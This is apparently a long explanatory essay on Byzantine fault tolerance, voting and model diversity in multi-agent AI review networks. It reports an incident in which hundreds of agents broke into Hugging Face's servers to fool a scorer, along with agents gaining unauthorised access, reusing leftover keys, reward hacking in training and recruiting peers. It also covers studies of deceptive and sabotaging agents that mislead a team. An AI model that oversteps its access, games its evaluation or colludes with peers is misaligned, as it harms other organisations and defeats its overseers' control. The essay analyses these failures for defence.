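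METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, one of them concluded its task was impossible and left a message asking others for ideas. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then looked for a way to fool that check, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

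OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 joined the attack, and most of the other 500 were not active there at its height. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The 1,200 were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, and an unusual one, because an agent usually found the board while it was already looking for a way to cheat.

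The speed matters just as much for a fault bound. METR estimates that participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day, after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. A network of 1,200 voting members could tolerate at most 399 Byzantine ones. These agents were not voting, so the comparison is only about scale, but a count of attackers made early on 11 July would have been far too low by the afternoon.

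The agents' motives only partly fit the BAR model. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs because the results would help others. One described such an act in its reasoning as altruistic. A designer who assumed that each agent only maximised its own test score would not have predicted this, but the agents recruiting volunteers often targeted those with little budget left, which had less to lose. Another agent prepared a similar experiment but withdrew it after estimating the risk to its own task at more than 10%. The agents weighed the same choice differently even though most were copies of a single model.

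The agents METR studied coordinated less smoothly than the adversary in Castro and Liskov's proofs. Some ignored one another's requests to wait, overwrote shared work or mistakenly impersonated another agent. After one such mix-up, some agents began to sign their messages, and 19 of them published keys. The Byzantine worst case overstates what this group could do on any given day, but its coordination was improving within a week.

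### Was it misalignment?

OpenAI describes the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers. Each of these factors could support a different diagnosis.

The impossible tasks in OpenAI's tests were an accidental fault that explains why the agents got stuck, but not why they broke into another company's servers. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, argue that unsolvable tasks are a well-known way to produce cheating and that ExploitGym was itself a significant cause. They have a point, but the agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and METR found that they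 recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical.

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) treats reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as misalignment when the AI system knows that users would not want it and does it anyway. The Hugging Face agents meet that standard. They also meet the definition used here, because OpenAI had not set the goal of fooling the scorer and no outside attacker was steering them.

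Agents that joined late are harder to classify. METR notes that they received assignments from peers on the board and may have taken these for instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and found that this habit had spread to improvised channels. An agent that dropped its task because a peer told it to attack Hugging Face looks more like a hijacked agent, with a misaligned peer as the attacker. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed away, according to a passage of METR's report that a LessWrong commenter quotes.

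The evidence suggests that the misalignment depends on context rather than on a stable hidden goal. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it calls similar results for its coding product preliminary. If these results hold up, they are encouraging for ordinary deployments, but they also mean that seven reviewers with one system prompt all depend on the same few paragraphs of text to behave well.

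The tendency had already appeared in training. OpenAI found one case in which an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. Agents cheated and probed surrounding systems more often over training runs that led to the main model. About 95% of the agents involved used that model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

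No outsider has verified this account of the cause. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and its investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, which is the information needed to classify incidents by cause.

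### How misbehaviour spreads without an attacker

In the Hugging Face case, nobody planted an instruction for the agents to pass on. Anderson describes two ways misalignment can spread in such a network. Agents can pass it to each other as ideas or habits, or some feature of a shared environment, such as a website or a company's codebase, can misalign every agent that works there in the same way.

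OpenAI's records contain examples of both. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the shared repository asking any other agent to upload it. The request was not hostile. The next day, other agents probing the repository found notes like it and started to write their own, and by 26 May their exchanges had helped some of them gain unauthorised internet access. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository and used them to regain administrator access, so in this case leftover files were enough to carry the problem from one model to another.

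Agents also used their peers' behavior as a justification. Anderson cites an agent that reasoned it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". Influence was also concentrated. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

The strength of this social effect is unclear because most agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board. Anderson suggests that they may have been easier to persuade because the messages excused what they were doing anyway. He cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of misaligned ideas easy to mitigate for now. He also cites Weckbecker and colleagues, who studied spread through hidden associations, which would be much harder to filter.

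Even a modest persuasive effect could defeat a fault bound. If each honest payment reviewer tends to accept a change once two colleagues have argued for it, two misaligned agents could persuade the other five to accept a harmful change, although none of the five has an unwanted goal or has received a planted command.

Anderson also argues that groups like this will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members started with. An agent with a difficult goal has more reason to recruit others, and if new goals arise within the group, agents will try hardest to spread the ones that need the most help. The first half of the argument fits July's events, because the agents sought out other agents when they got stuck. There is no sign yet of the second half. The Hugging Face agents took over a good deal of another company's infrastructure, but they still wanted only to pass their tests.

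## What adding agents and voting does against each threat

A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most voters avoid it. Whether they do depends on what causes the mistake, and the difference is easy to calculate for the seven payment reviewers.

Suppose each change is either good or bad, each agent votes to approve or reject it, and four matching votes decide. A trusted program counts the votes. Each honest agent misjudges 10% of changes.

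### The same vote under three threats

If the agents make their mistakes independently, the network goes wrong only when at least four of them misjudge the same change:

- The chance that four particular agents are wrong and the other three are right is 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.0073%.
- There are 35 ways to pick four agents out of seven, so exactly four are wrong in about 0.255% of cases.
- Exactly five are wrong in 0.017% of cases, and six or seven in less than 0.001%.

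The total is about 0.27%. Voting has cut the error rate from one in ten to about one in 370.

A hijacked agent always votes for the outcome the attacker wants, so the attacker needs fewer honest mistakes to reach four votes:

- **One hijacked agent:** at least three of the six honest agents must be wrong, which happens in 1.6% of cases.
- **Two:** at least two of the five honest agents must be wrong. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 8.1%.
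- **Three:** one mistake among the four honest agents is enough. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.
- **Four:** the attacker has a majority and always wins.

With two hijacked agents among them, seven reviewers are only slightly more reliable than one honest reviewer working alone, who would be wrong 10% of the time. With three, they are much less reliable than that reviewer. These error rates apply to the reviews the attacker chooses to attack, so long periods without attacks don't lower them.

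The same figures hold if one, two or three agents are misaligned and want the bad change to go live. Suppose instead that all seven are copies of one model and share an unwanted goal that makes every copy vote wrongly in 2% of cases. In the other 98%, the agents make only their usual independent mistakes. The chance of a wrong decision is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0027, or about 2.27%, of which 2 percentage points come from the shared goal.

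The agents' individual error rates would again make the danger look smaller than it is. Each agent is wrong in 11.8% of cases instead of 10%. At that rate, the agents would together make a wrong decision in only 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent.

The payment team's deployment server releases a change only with five approvals, which is stricter than a simple majority. The table shows the effect of this rule, assuming that hijacked agents approve bad changes and reject good ones.

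| Hijacked agents | Majority of four decides wrongly | Bad change gets five approvals | Good change fails to get five approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 11% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.86% | 41% |
| 3 | 34% | 5.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 27% | 100% |

This is probably a good trade for payment code, since a delayed change usually does less harm than one that charges customers twice. It works badly if the attacker wants to hold up a security fix, because three hijacked agents can block the fix every time.

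### What more agents change

The company could also add eight more reviewers and require a majority of eight out of fifteen. The table compares the chance of a wrong decision in the two networks.

| Threat | 7 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0.27% | 0.003% |
| Three agents hijacked one at a time | 34% | 0.43% |
| Planted passage that fools each agent half the time | 61% | 65% |
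| Shared goal that comes into play in 2% of cases | 2.27% | 2.00% |

Adding agents helps a great deal against independent mistakes. It also helps against an attacker who must put effort into capturing each agent, such as one who steals credentials, because three captured agents hold a much smaller share of the vote in a group of fifteen than in a group of seven.

Adding agents and voting makes things slightly worse when every reviewer reads the same planted passage. An agent that falls for the passage votes wrongly, and one that doesn't still makes its usual mistakes, so each agent is wrong 55% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a larger jury is more reliable only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, every extra pair of jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. As before, the calculation assumes that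 the passage fools each agent independently.

Against the shared goal, adding copies removes only the part of the risk that comes from ordinary mistakes, about 0.27 percentage points. The risk can't fall below 2%, for the same reason that copies with a common blind spot have a minimum risk of error.

### What a vote cannot protect

All of this concerns decisions that the network takes together. An agent can do other kinds of harm without winning a vote.

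Voting can't undo the leak of a secret. Each reviewer might hold a password for the customer database so that it can test changes. If C is hijacked, it can send that password to the attacker, and the other six agents' votes can't take it back. C could also leak the password by accident, by pasting it into a public error report, or through misalignment, by giving it to an outside testing service because that gets changes approved faster.

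For secrets that every agent holds, the fault bound is therefore zero, and adding agents raises the risk. If each agent has a 1% chance of leaking the password in a given month, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is 6.8% with seven agents and 14% with fifteen.

Cryptography can help protect some secrets. For example, the company can split a signing key among seven agents so that any five can sign together and no agent ever holds the whole key. But a reviewer has to read payment code to judge it, so the company can't split the code in the same way. It can only limit what each agent sees and where each agent can send data.

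An agent can also take some actions alone, and voting doesn't prevent these even when it works perfectly. If C's test environment is connected to the live payment system, C can issue refunds or delete records during a test, before anyone votes. C can also act before a vote if it has its own login to the deployment server.

The vote therefore needs a gate that every harmful action must pass through. In He and Yu's design, a committee approves a change, and a separate runtime boundary admits or blocks execution according to the committee's certificate. In the payment network, the deployment server can be this gate if it is the only program able to alter the live system and accepts no change without five approvals. C's tests would have to run on a copy of the system with invented customers.

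The gate also has to check what each approval covers. In He and Yu's model, each vote identifies the exact change, the state of the system and the package of evidence, so nobody can combine votes about different versions. Without this rule, a hijacked agent that prepares the release could collect five honest approvals for one version of the code and attach them to another.

### When one agent can persuade the rest

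The voting arithmetic applies only when a hijacked agent can't influence other agents' votes. In many networks, agents read one another's answers before voting, so a hijacked agent can also mislead the others. Suppose two hijacked reviewers write comments that raise the error rate of the other five from 10% to 30%. The chance of a wrong majority decision then rises from 8.1% to 47%.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured what one deceptive agent can do to a team of seven that does not vote. The design, called Mixture of Agents, has three layers. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final agent, the aggregator, combines the improved answers into one.

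On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general questions, an AI judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. The aggregator's model, Llama 3.1 70B, won 38.1% of these comparisons alone and 49.2% with the team's help, adjusted for answer length. When Wolf and colleagues told one agent in the second layer to argue for the opposite conclusion, the rate fell to 37.9%, erasing the benefit of the other five agents.

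The damage was greater in a reading test, where the team answered 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator never saw the passage and had to rely on the other agents' arguments. In the most severe case, each of those agents saw only part of the passage. An honest team scored 92.8%, while a team with one deceptive agent in the second layer scored 44.3%.

When Wolf and colleagues then removed the deceptive agent's answer, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points, even though the aggregator also lost that agent's part of the passage. The group of agents therefore did far better with a missing member (a crash fault) than with a deceptive one (a Byzantine fault).

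The same experiment separates honest error from sabotage more clearly than most. Wolf and colleagues gave a "promoter" the same instructions as an honest agent but a wrong answer to defend, so it misled the team without knowing it, like a payment reviewer who works from yesterday's test results. An "opposer" also argued against the correct answer and could invent evidence. The table gives the team's accuracy when every agent except the aggregator could read the full passage and the aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B.

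| Misleading agents among the six advisers | Promoters | Opposers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| One | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Three | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| Six | 27.2% | 8.2% |

Without any advice, the aggregator scored 46.2%. It scored much higher than that when three of its six advisers were honestly mistaken, but lower when three were saboteurs. Using a more capable aggregator did not reliably solve the problem. On AlpacaEval, one deceptive agent harmed large aggregators about as much as small ones.

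Wolf and colleagues also tried to restore the team's accuracy with voting. The aggregator answered each question several times, each time from a different subset of the second layer's answers, and the majority answer became the final one. In the most severe reading test, this raised accuracy from 44% to only 61%. One reason may be that a single bad answer still appears in many of the subsets. Three answers form seven non-empty subsets, and each answer appears in four of them.

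A method that took less compute worked better. It sorted the second layer's answers into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group before the aggregator read the rest, which raised accuracy to 82%. On AlpacaEval it recovered the full benefit of the team. But it assumes that the liar is in the minority. If two of the three agents in the second layer told the same lie, it would tend to discard the honest answer.

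### Can a network survive six malicious agents out of seven?

Byzantine theorems show that, in most settings, a network can tolerate liars only if they make up less than a third of its members, which means at most two in a network of seven. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that networks of seven language-model agents reached correct answers with six malicious members, and say that their results often exceed the one-third bound.

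The experiments used several kinds of network, such as a chain, a star and a complete network, in which every agent receives messages from every other. The agents answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and questions from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Each task had ten questions, chosen because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones wrong.

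In the first experiment, the honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the six "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. All seven had the same helpful instructions, and none was trying to deceive anyone. After several rounds of discussion in the complete network, the group correctly answered nine of the ten mathematics problems and eight of the ten safety questions.

The mathematics result is less surprising than it sounds, because the seven agents were already right 63% of the time on average before any discussion. Even if the honest agent had answered every question correctly, the six malicious ones must have been right at least 57% of the time on average. They were much weaker on the safety questions, so discussion did correct errors in that test, but the outcome depended on the network. In a star network with a weak agent at the centre, the group got only one safety question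 in ten right.

Zheng and colleagues then added a confidence score to each answer. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if it has a higher score than its own, and the network selects the answer with the highest average score. The number of supporters matters only in a tie, so one confident agent can override six less confident ones.

They obtained the scores in two ways. The simpler was to ask each agent to state its confidence honestly as a number between 0 and 1. With these scores, the complete network answered nine out of ten mathematics questions correctly, but only three out of ten of the safety questions.

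The perfect results come from the other version, which used two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. A small classifier estimated whether each model's answer was right from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the honest agent's model answered correctly and the others' model did not, so exactly one agent in seven started with the right answer. The network selected that answer every time, in every arrangement. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, and that figure doesn't account for how the questions were chosen.

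None of this contradicts the one-third bound, for several reasons:

- **The malicious agents followed the protocol.** They gave their best answers, sent the same answer to everyone and did not collude. They were subject to accidental faults of the epistemic kind, and the bound is about members that may do anything.
- **The answers were checkable.** The impossibility proof depends on an honest agent that sees the same messages whichever of its peers is lying and has no other way to tell. An agent that can do the sum itself has another way, and can recognise a correct answer from a single peer.
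- **The confidence scores were honest.** Either the agents reported them as instructed or a trusted classifier read them off directly. A Byzantine agent could claim any score, and an agent on an attacker's machine could send false activations too.
- **The experiment measured something else.** The classical theorems promise that all honest agents reach the same decision. With only one honest agent that promise is empty. Zheng and colleagues counted correct answers instead. In the chain, the classifier version always selected the right answer, yet only 43% of the agents held it at the end.

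A test purchase gives the payment reviewers the same advantage. If one honest agent finds a double charge, it can send the others a test to repeat, and the result settles the question even if six agents voted wrongly. Without such a test, the others have to trust the agent's stated confidence, which they can't check.

### One agent that lies about its confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when that trust is misplaced. They divide Byzantine agents into two kinds. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. An adversarial agent does not follow the protocol and may give wrong answers on purpose or tell different neighbours different things.

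Other agents can't tell faulty agents from adversarial ones by their messages, but Lee and colleagues expect the two to respond differently to discussion. They regard a faulty agent as only temporarily Byzantine, because its peers may persuade it to correct its mistake. These categories fit accidental faults and hijacking quite well. A misaligned reviewer that follows every voting rule but deliberately approves bad code belongs with the adversarial agents, since better arguments won't change its goal.

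By this standard, all six of Zheng and colleagues' malicious agents were merely faulty. Lee and colleagues therefore built a network with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary answered each question with a stored reply to an unrelated question and reported a confidence of 1.0.

In a complete network, the agents answered 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one. Under Zheng and colleagues' method, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before discussion to 14.3% after it. The average includes the adversary, so the highest possible score was about 86%. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% because they gave up correct answers for an answer that came with a higher number. The method had worked with six weak agents, but it failed with one adversary among seven agents, which is well within the classical bound.

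Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about themselves. Fitted to their seven-agent network, it runs as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores each answer it receives, after trying to solve the problem itself.
3. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
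4. It reconsiders its answer in the light of the rest, then repeats the process for six rounds in all.

With this method, average accuracy on the commonsense questions was 69.5% both before and after discussion. On 100 harder mathematics problems with older models, average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 54.1% with this method and fell from 52.7% to 42.3% with Zheng and colleagues' method.

The method has a mathematical guarantee that depends on how densely the agents are connected. Lee and colleagues assume that no agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. They also require that, of any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. A network of seven agents, all connected to each other, meets this requirement for F up to 3. When both conditions hold, discarding answers never splits the network into isolated parts, and every answer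 an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent.

This allows for three Byzantine agents instead of the classical two, but it does not guarantee that the honest agents agree, and the scores are only as reliable as the model that assigns them. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident weak agent could reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. If all seven payment reviewers share a blind spot, each will give a high score to the same bad review.

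The method also requires many model calls. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice in every round, so seven agents make 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a plain vote.

In one experiment, a plain vote would have done better than discussion. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Before any discussion, all four had solved every problem, so a majority vote would have been right every time. After discussion, they were right 93% of the time under Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% under Zheng and colleagues' method. Discussion is more useful when the honest agents don't already have a majority for the right answer, but an operator rarely knows in advance whether they do.

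Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which replied with an answer to an unrelated question. An agent that works through the problem can easily reject such a reply. A hijacked payment reviewer would write a plausible explanation of why the billing code is sound. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting self-reported confidence, but much weaker evidence that having the receiving agent score replies would stop an agent that lies carefully.

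Jo and Park, whose evaluators also score other agents' answers, found signs of the same weakness. On 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, their system chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. But they simulated those votes by assuming that the leader always proposed an answer only just good enough to pass, which puts voting at a disadvantage. In a detailed example, the evaluators' combined score was 83.0 for a wrong answer and 55.6 for a correct one, although only one of the nine evaluators was malicious.

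### Saboteurs that prevent a decision

An attacker may also be satisfied if the network decides nothing. Berdoz and colleagues found that their agents often failed to agree on a number even when all were honest. They then repeated the game with one to four Byzantine agents, or saboteurs, added to eight honest ones, running each combination 25 times. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid result.

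The stopping rule contributed to this, because it required votes from two-thirds of all agents, including the saboteurs. With three saboteurs among eleven agents, stopping the game took eight votes. If the saboteurs never voted to stop, all eight honest agents had to do so at the same time, and one hesitant agent could keep the game going.

These saboteurs were also weaker than the Byzantine agents in the theorems, because they had to send everyone the same message. That restriction matters more for safety than for liveness.

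Still, the experiment can't show that attackers in general prefer to cause delays. Berdoz and colleagues told the saboteurs to keep the honest agents from agreeing and counted a missed deadline as a win, so the saboteurs had no reason to push for a particular number. But someone who hijacks a payment reviewer to get a fraudulent change approved gains nothing from a timeout.

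## What mixing different models does against each threat

Copies of one model share its blind spots, its weakness to particular tricks and any unwanted goal, so the payment company might run its seven reviewers on models from several developers. This helps only if different models fail on different changes. Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s with human-written programs.

### Programs that people wrote separately

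In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978 and notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Interest survived mainly among people who work on safety-critical systems. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with N-version programming again.

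The method's promised reliability depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results from each run with those of a trusted reference program.

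Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students made the same mistakes without copying. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, so the teaching at one university can't explain the overlap.

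Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, but only for the one problem they tested, and they did not claim that voting fails. No more than eight programs ever failed on the same input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Calculating a system's reliability from the failure rates of its parts is dangerous, however, because the parts may not fail independently.

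### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even when nobody copies. They imagine drawing versions at random from a large pool of possible programs. Let θ(x) be the share of the pool that fails on input x, so that θ is high for hard inputs. For two versions, the argument runs as follows:

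1. A randomly drawn version fails on input x with probability θ(x). Its overall failure rate, p, is the average of θ over all inputs.
2. For any one input, the two draws are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Over all inputs, both versions therefore fail with a probability equal to the average of θ².
4. The variance of θ is, by definition, the average of θ² minus p². The probability that both fail is therefore **p² + Var(θ)**.

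If two versions failed independently, both would fail on a random input with probability p², where p is the average probability that one version fails. The variance in difficulty across inputs adds to p², and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice, two versions therefore nearly always fail together more often than independence predicts.

The payment company would be in the same position if it picked its models at random. Suppose 1% of models misjudge each change in nine-tenths of changes, but half misjudge each change in the remaining tenth, perhaps because those changes involve currency conversion. The average error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If two reviewers' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.35% of changes, but the actual figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%.

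The effect on a vote among seven is even larger. The majority is wrong in 5.0% of cases, compared with about 0.04% if the errors were independent, because the vote is wrong half the time on the hard changes. Paying for seven models instead of one reduces the company's error rate only from 5.9% to 5.0%. If 60% of models misjudged the hard changes, seven reviewers would be wrong slightly more often than one, in 7.1% of cases compared with 6.9%.

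A designer can try to do better by forcing the versions to differ, for instance by requiring different methods. In Littlewood and Miller's (1989) model of this approach, methods A and B each have their own hard inputs, described by θ_A and θ_B, and the probability that both fail is p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the pair can then, in theory, fail together less often than independent versions.

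Suppose method A has a 50% error rate on one tenth of the changes, method B has a 50% error rate on a different tenth, and both have a 1% error rate elsewhere. Each method's overall error rate is still 5.9%, but both are now wrong on the same change only 0.11% of the time.

The payment company could therefore have one agent read the code, another make test purchases and a third compare account totals before and after. But it would have to guess which methods have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate diversity in certain systems that need only one version to work. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that holds without conditions that are impossible to verify in practice.

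These models also suit human programmers better than AI developers. Salako and Strigini (2013) write in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that most of them apply to versions that teams develop in rigorous isolation. AI developers, however, train on much of the same public text and try to improve on the same benchmarks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

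### How often AI models are wrong together

Even a small overlap in reviewers' errors can cause most of the wrong majorities in a vote. If seven reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.27% of cases. Suppose instead that all seven are wrong together in 2% of cases and err independently in the rest. To keep each reviewer's total at 10%, its error rate in the other 98% must be 8/98, or about 8.2%, which gives a wrong majority in 0.13% of those cases. The total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0013, or about 2.1%, almost eight times the rate with fully independent errors.

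In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for such overlap in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

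Choosing models from different developers reduced shared errors only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. Agreement on wrong answers rose by about 5.5 points when one model in a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between models). So a company that picks the best model from each developer may get less diversity than it expects.

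Shared errors also make one model a less reliable check on another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

However, these agreement rates do not show how often two models are wrong at the same time. The payment company needs that rate because when reviewers can only approve or reject, two that are both wrong always cast the same vote.

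In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and counted how many models got each one right. All 15 were right on 31% of the questions, compared with about 1% expected if the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates. The questions evidently varied a great deal in difficulty, and such variation causes joint failure in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

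All 15 models got the same five questions wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Some of these questions were flawed. One was ambiguous, and another was about a document the models had not received. Seven payment reviewers from seven developers would likewise all be wrong if the engineer's ticket left out a requirement.

A majority vote among the 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together. That is a bit too strong, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average of about 0.75, and nobody knows which model is best until after the test. But 15 independent models with these accuracies would have scored about 0.98, so the shared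 errors lowered the vote's score substantially. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting cannot identify which one.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from different developers on 500 everyday calculation tasks and reports correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65 between the models' errors. Several of the researchers work for the company whose calculators supplied the correct answers, and the marking was strict about rounding. If two reviewers are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, that is 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent reviewers.

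Some pairs of models fail together more than others, and it may be possible to predict which pairs are safer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They used a file-compression program to measure how much each pair's answers had in common, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then adjusted for which characters the texts contained, so that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

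Tieman and Markou also compared the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Even after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning, they found that pairs whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers. The association was modest (average rank correlation −0.216) but negative on all ten benchmarks. The score for shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, where 0 means no more shared failure than chance.

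Even the most different pairs therefore failed together more than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou also looked only at pairs and did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote. The payment company could use their method to shortlist models, but would still have to test the whole committee on known bad changes. Even that testing is not enough for extremely rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

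Mixing models has a clearer benefit against outages, because independent services are rarely down at the same time. But this requires services that don't share a point of failure. Manrique and colleagues reached all 15 of their models through a single gateway, OpenRouter. Seven reviewers connected that way would all stop responding if it failed.

### A test of a mixed committee

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026) makes the most direct case for mixed committees. It proposes that validator agents examine each change to cloud infrastructure before a separate gate carries it out. The validators run on different models and have specialist roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The system weights their votes by past reliability, lets certain specialists veto a change, and limits the estimated correlation between any two validators' failures.

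He and Yu motivate this design by claiming that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures. The theorems do not need that assumption, although engineers usually rely on it when they choose f.

The tests used synthetic scenarios, such as deleting the only usable backup of a database. The main results come from 600 trials with unsafe changes and 1,250 with safe ones.

| Who reviews the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
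|---|---|---|
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Committee running one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full mixed committee | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Mixed committee without diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Committee with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

Mixing models accounts for only part of the drop in unsafe approvals from 21.0% to 0.3%. The single-model committee used only a compact, fast model, while the mixed one also included two frontier models. Replacing the specialist roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%, so different instructions may also matter a great deal.

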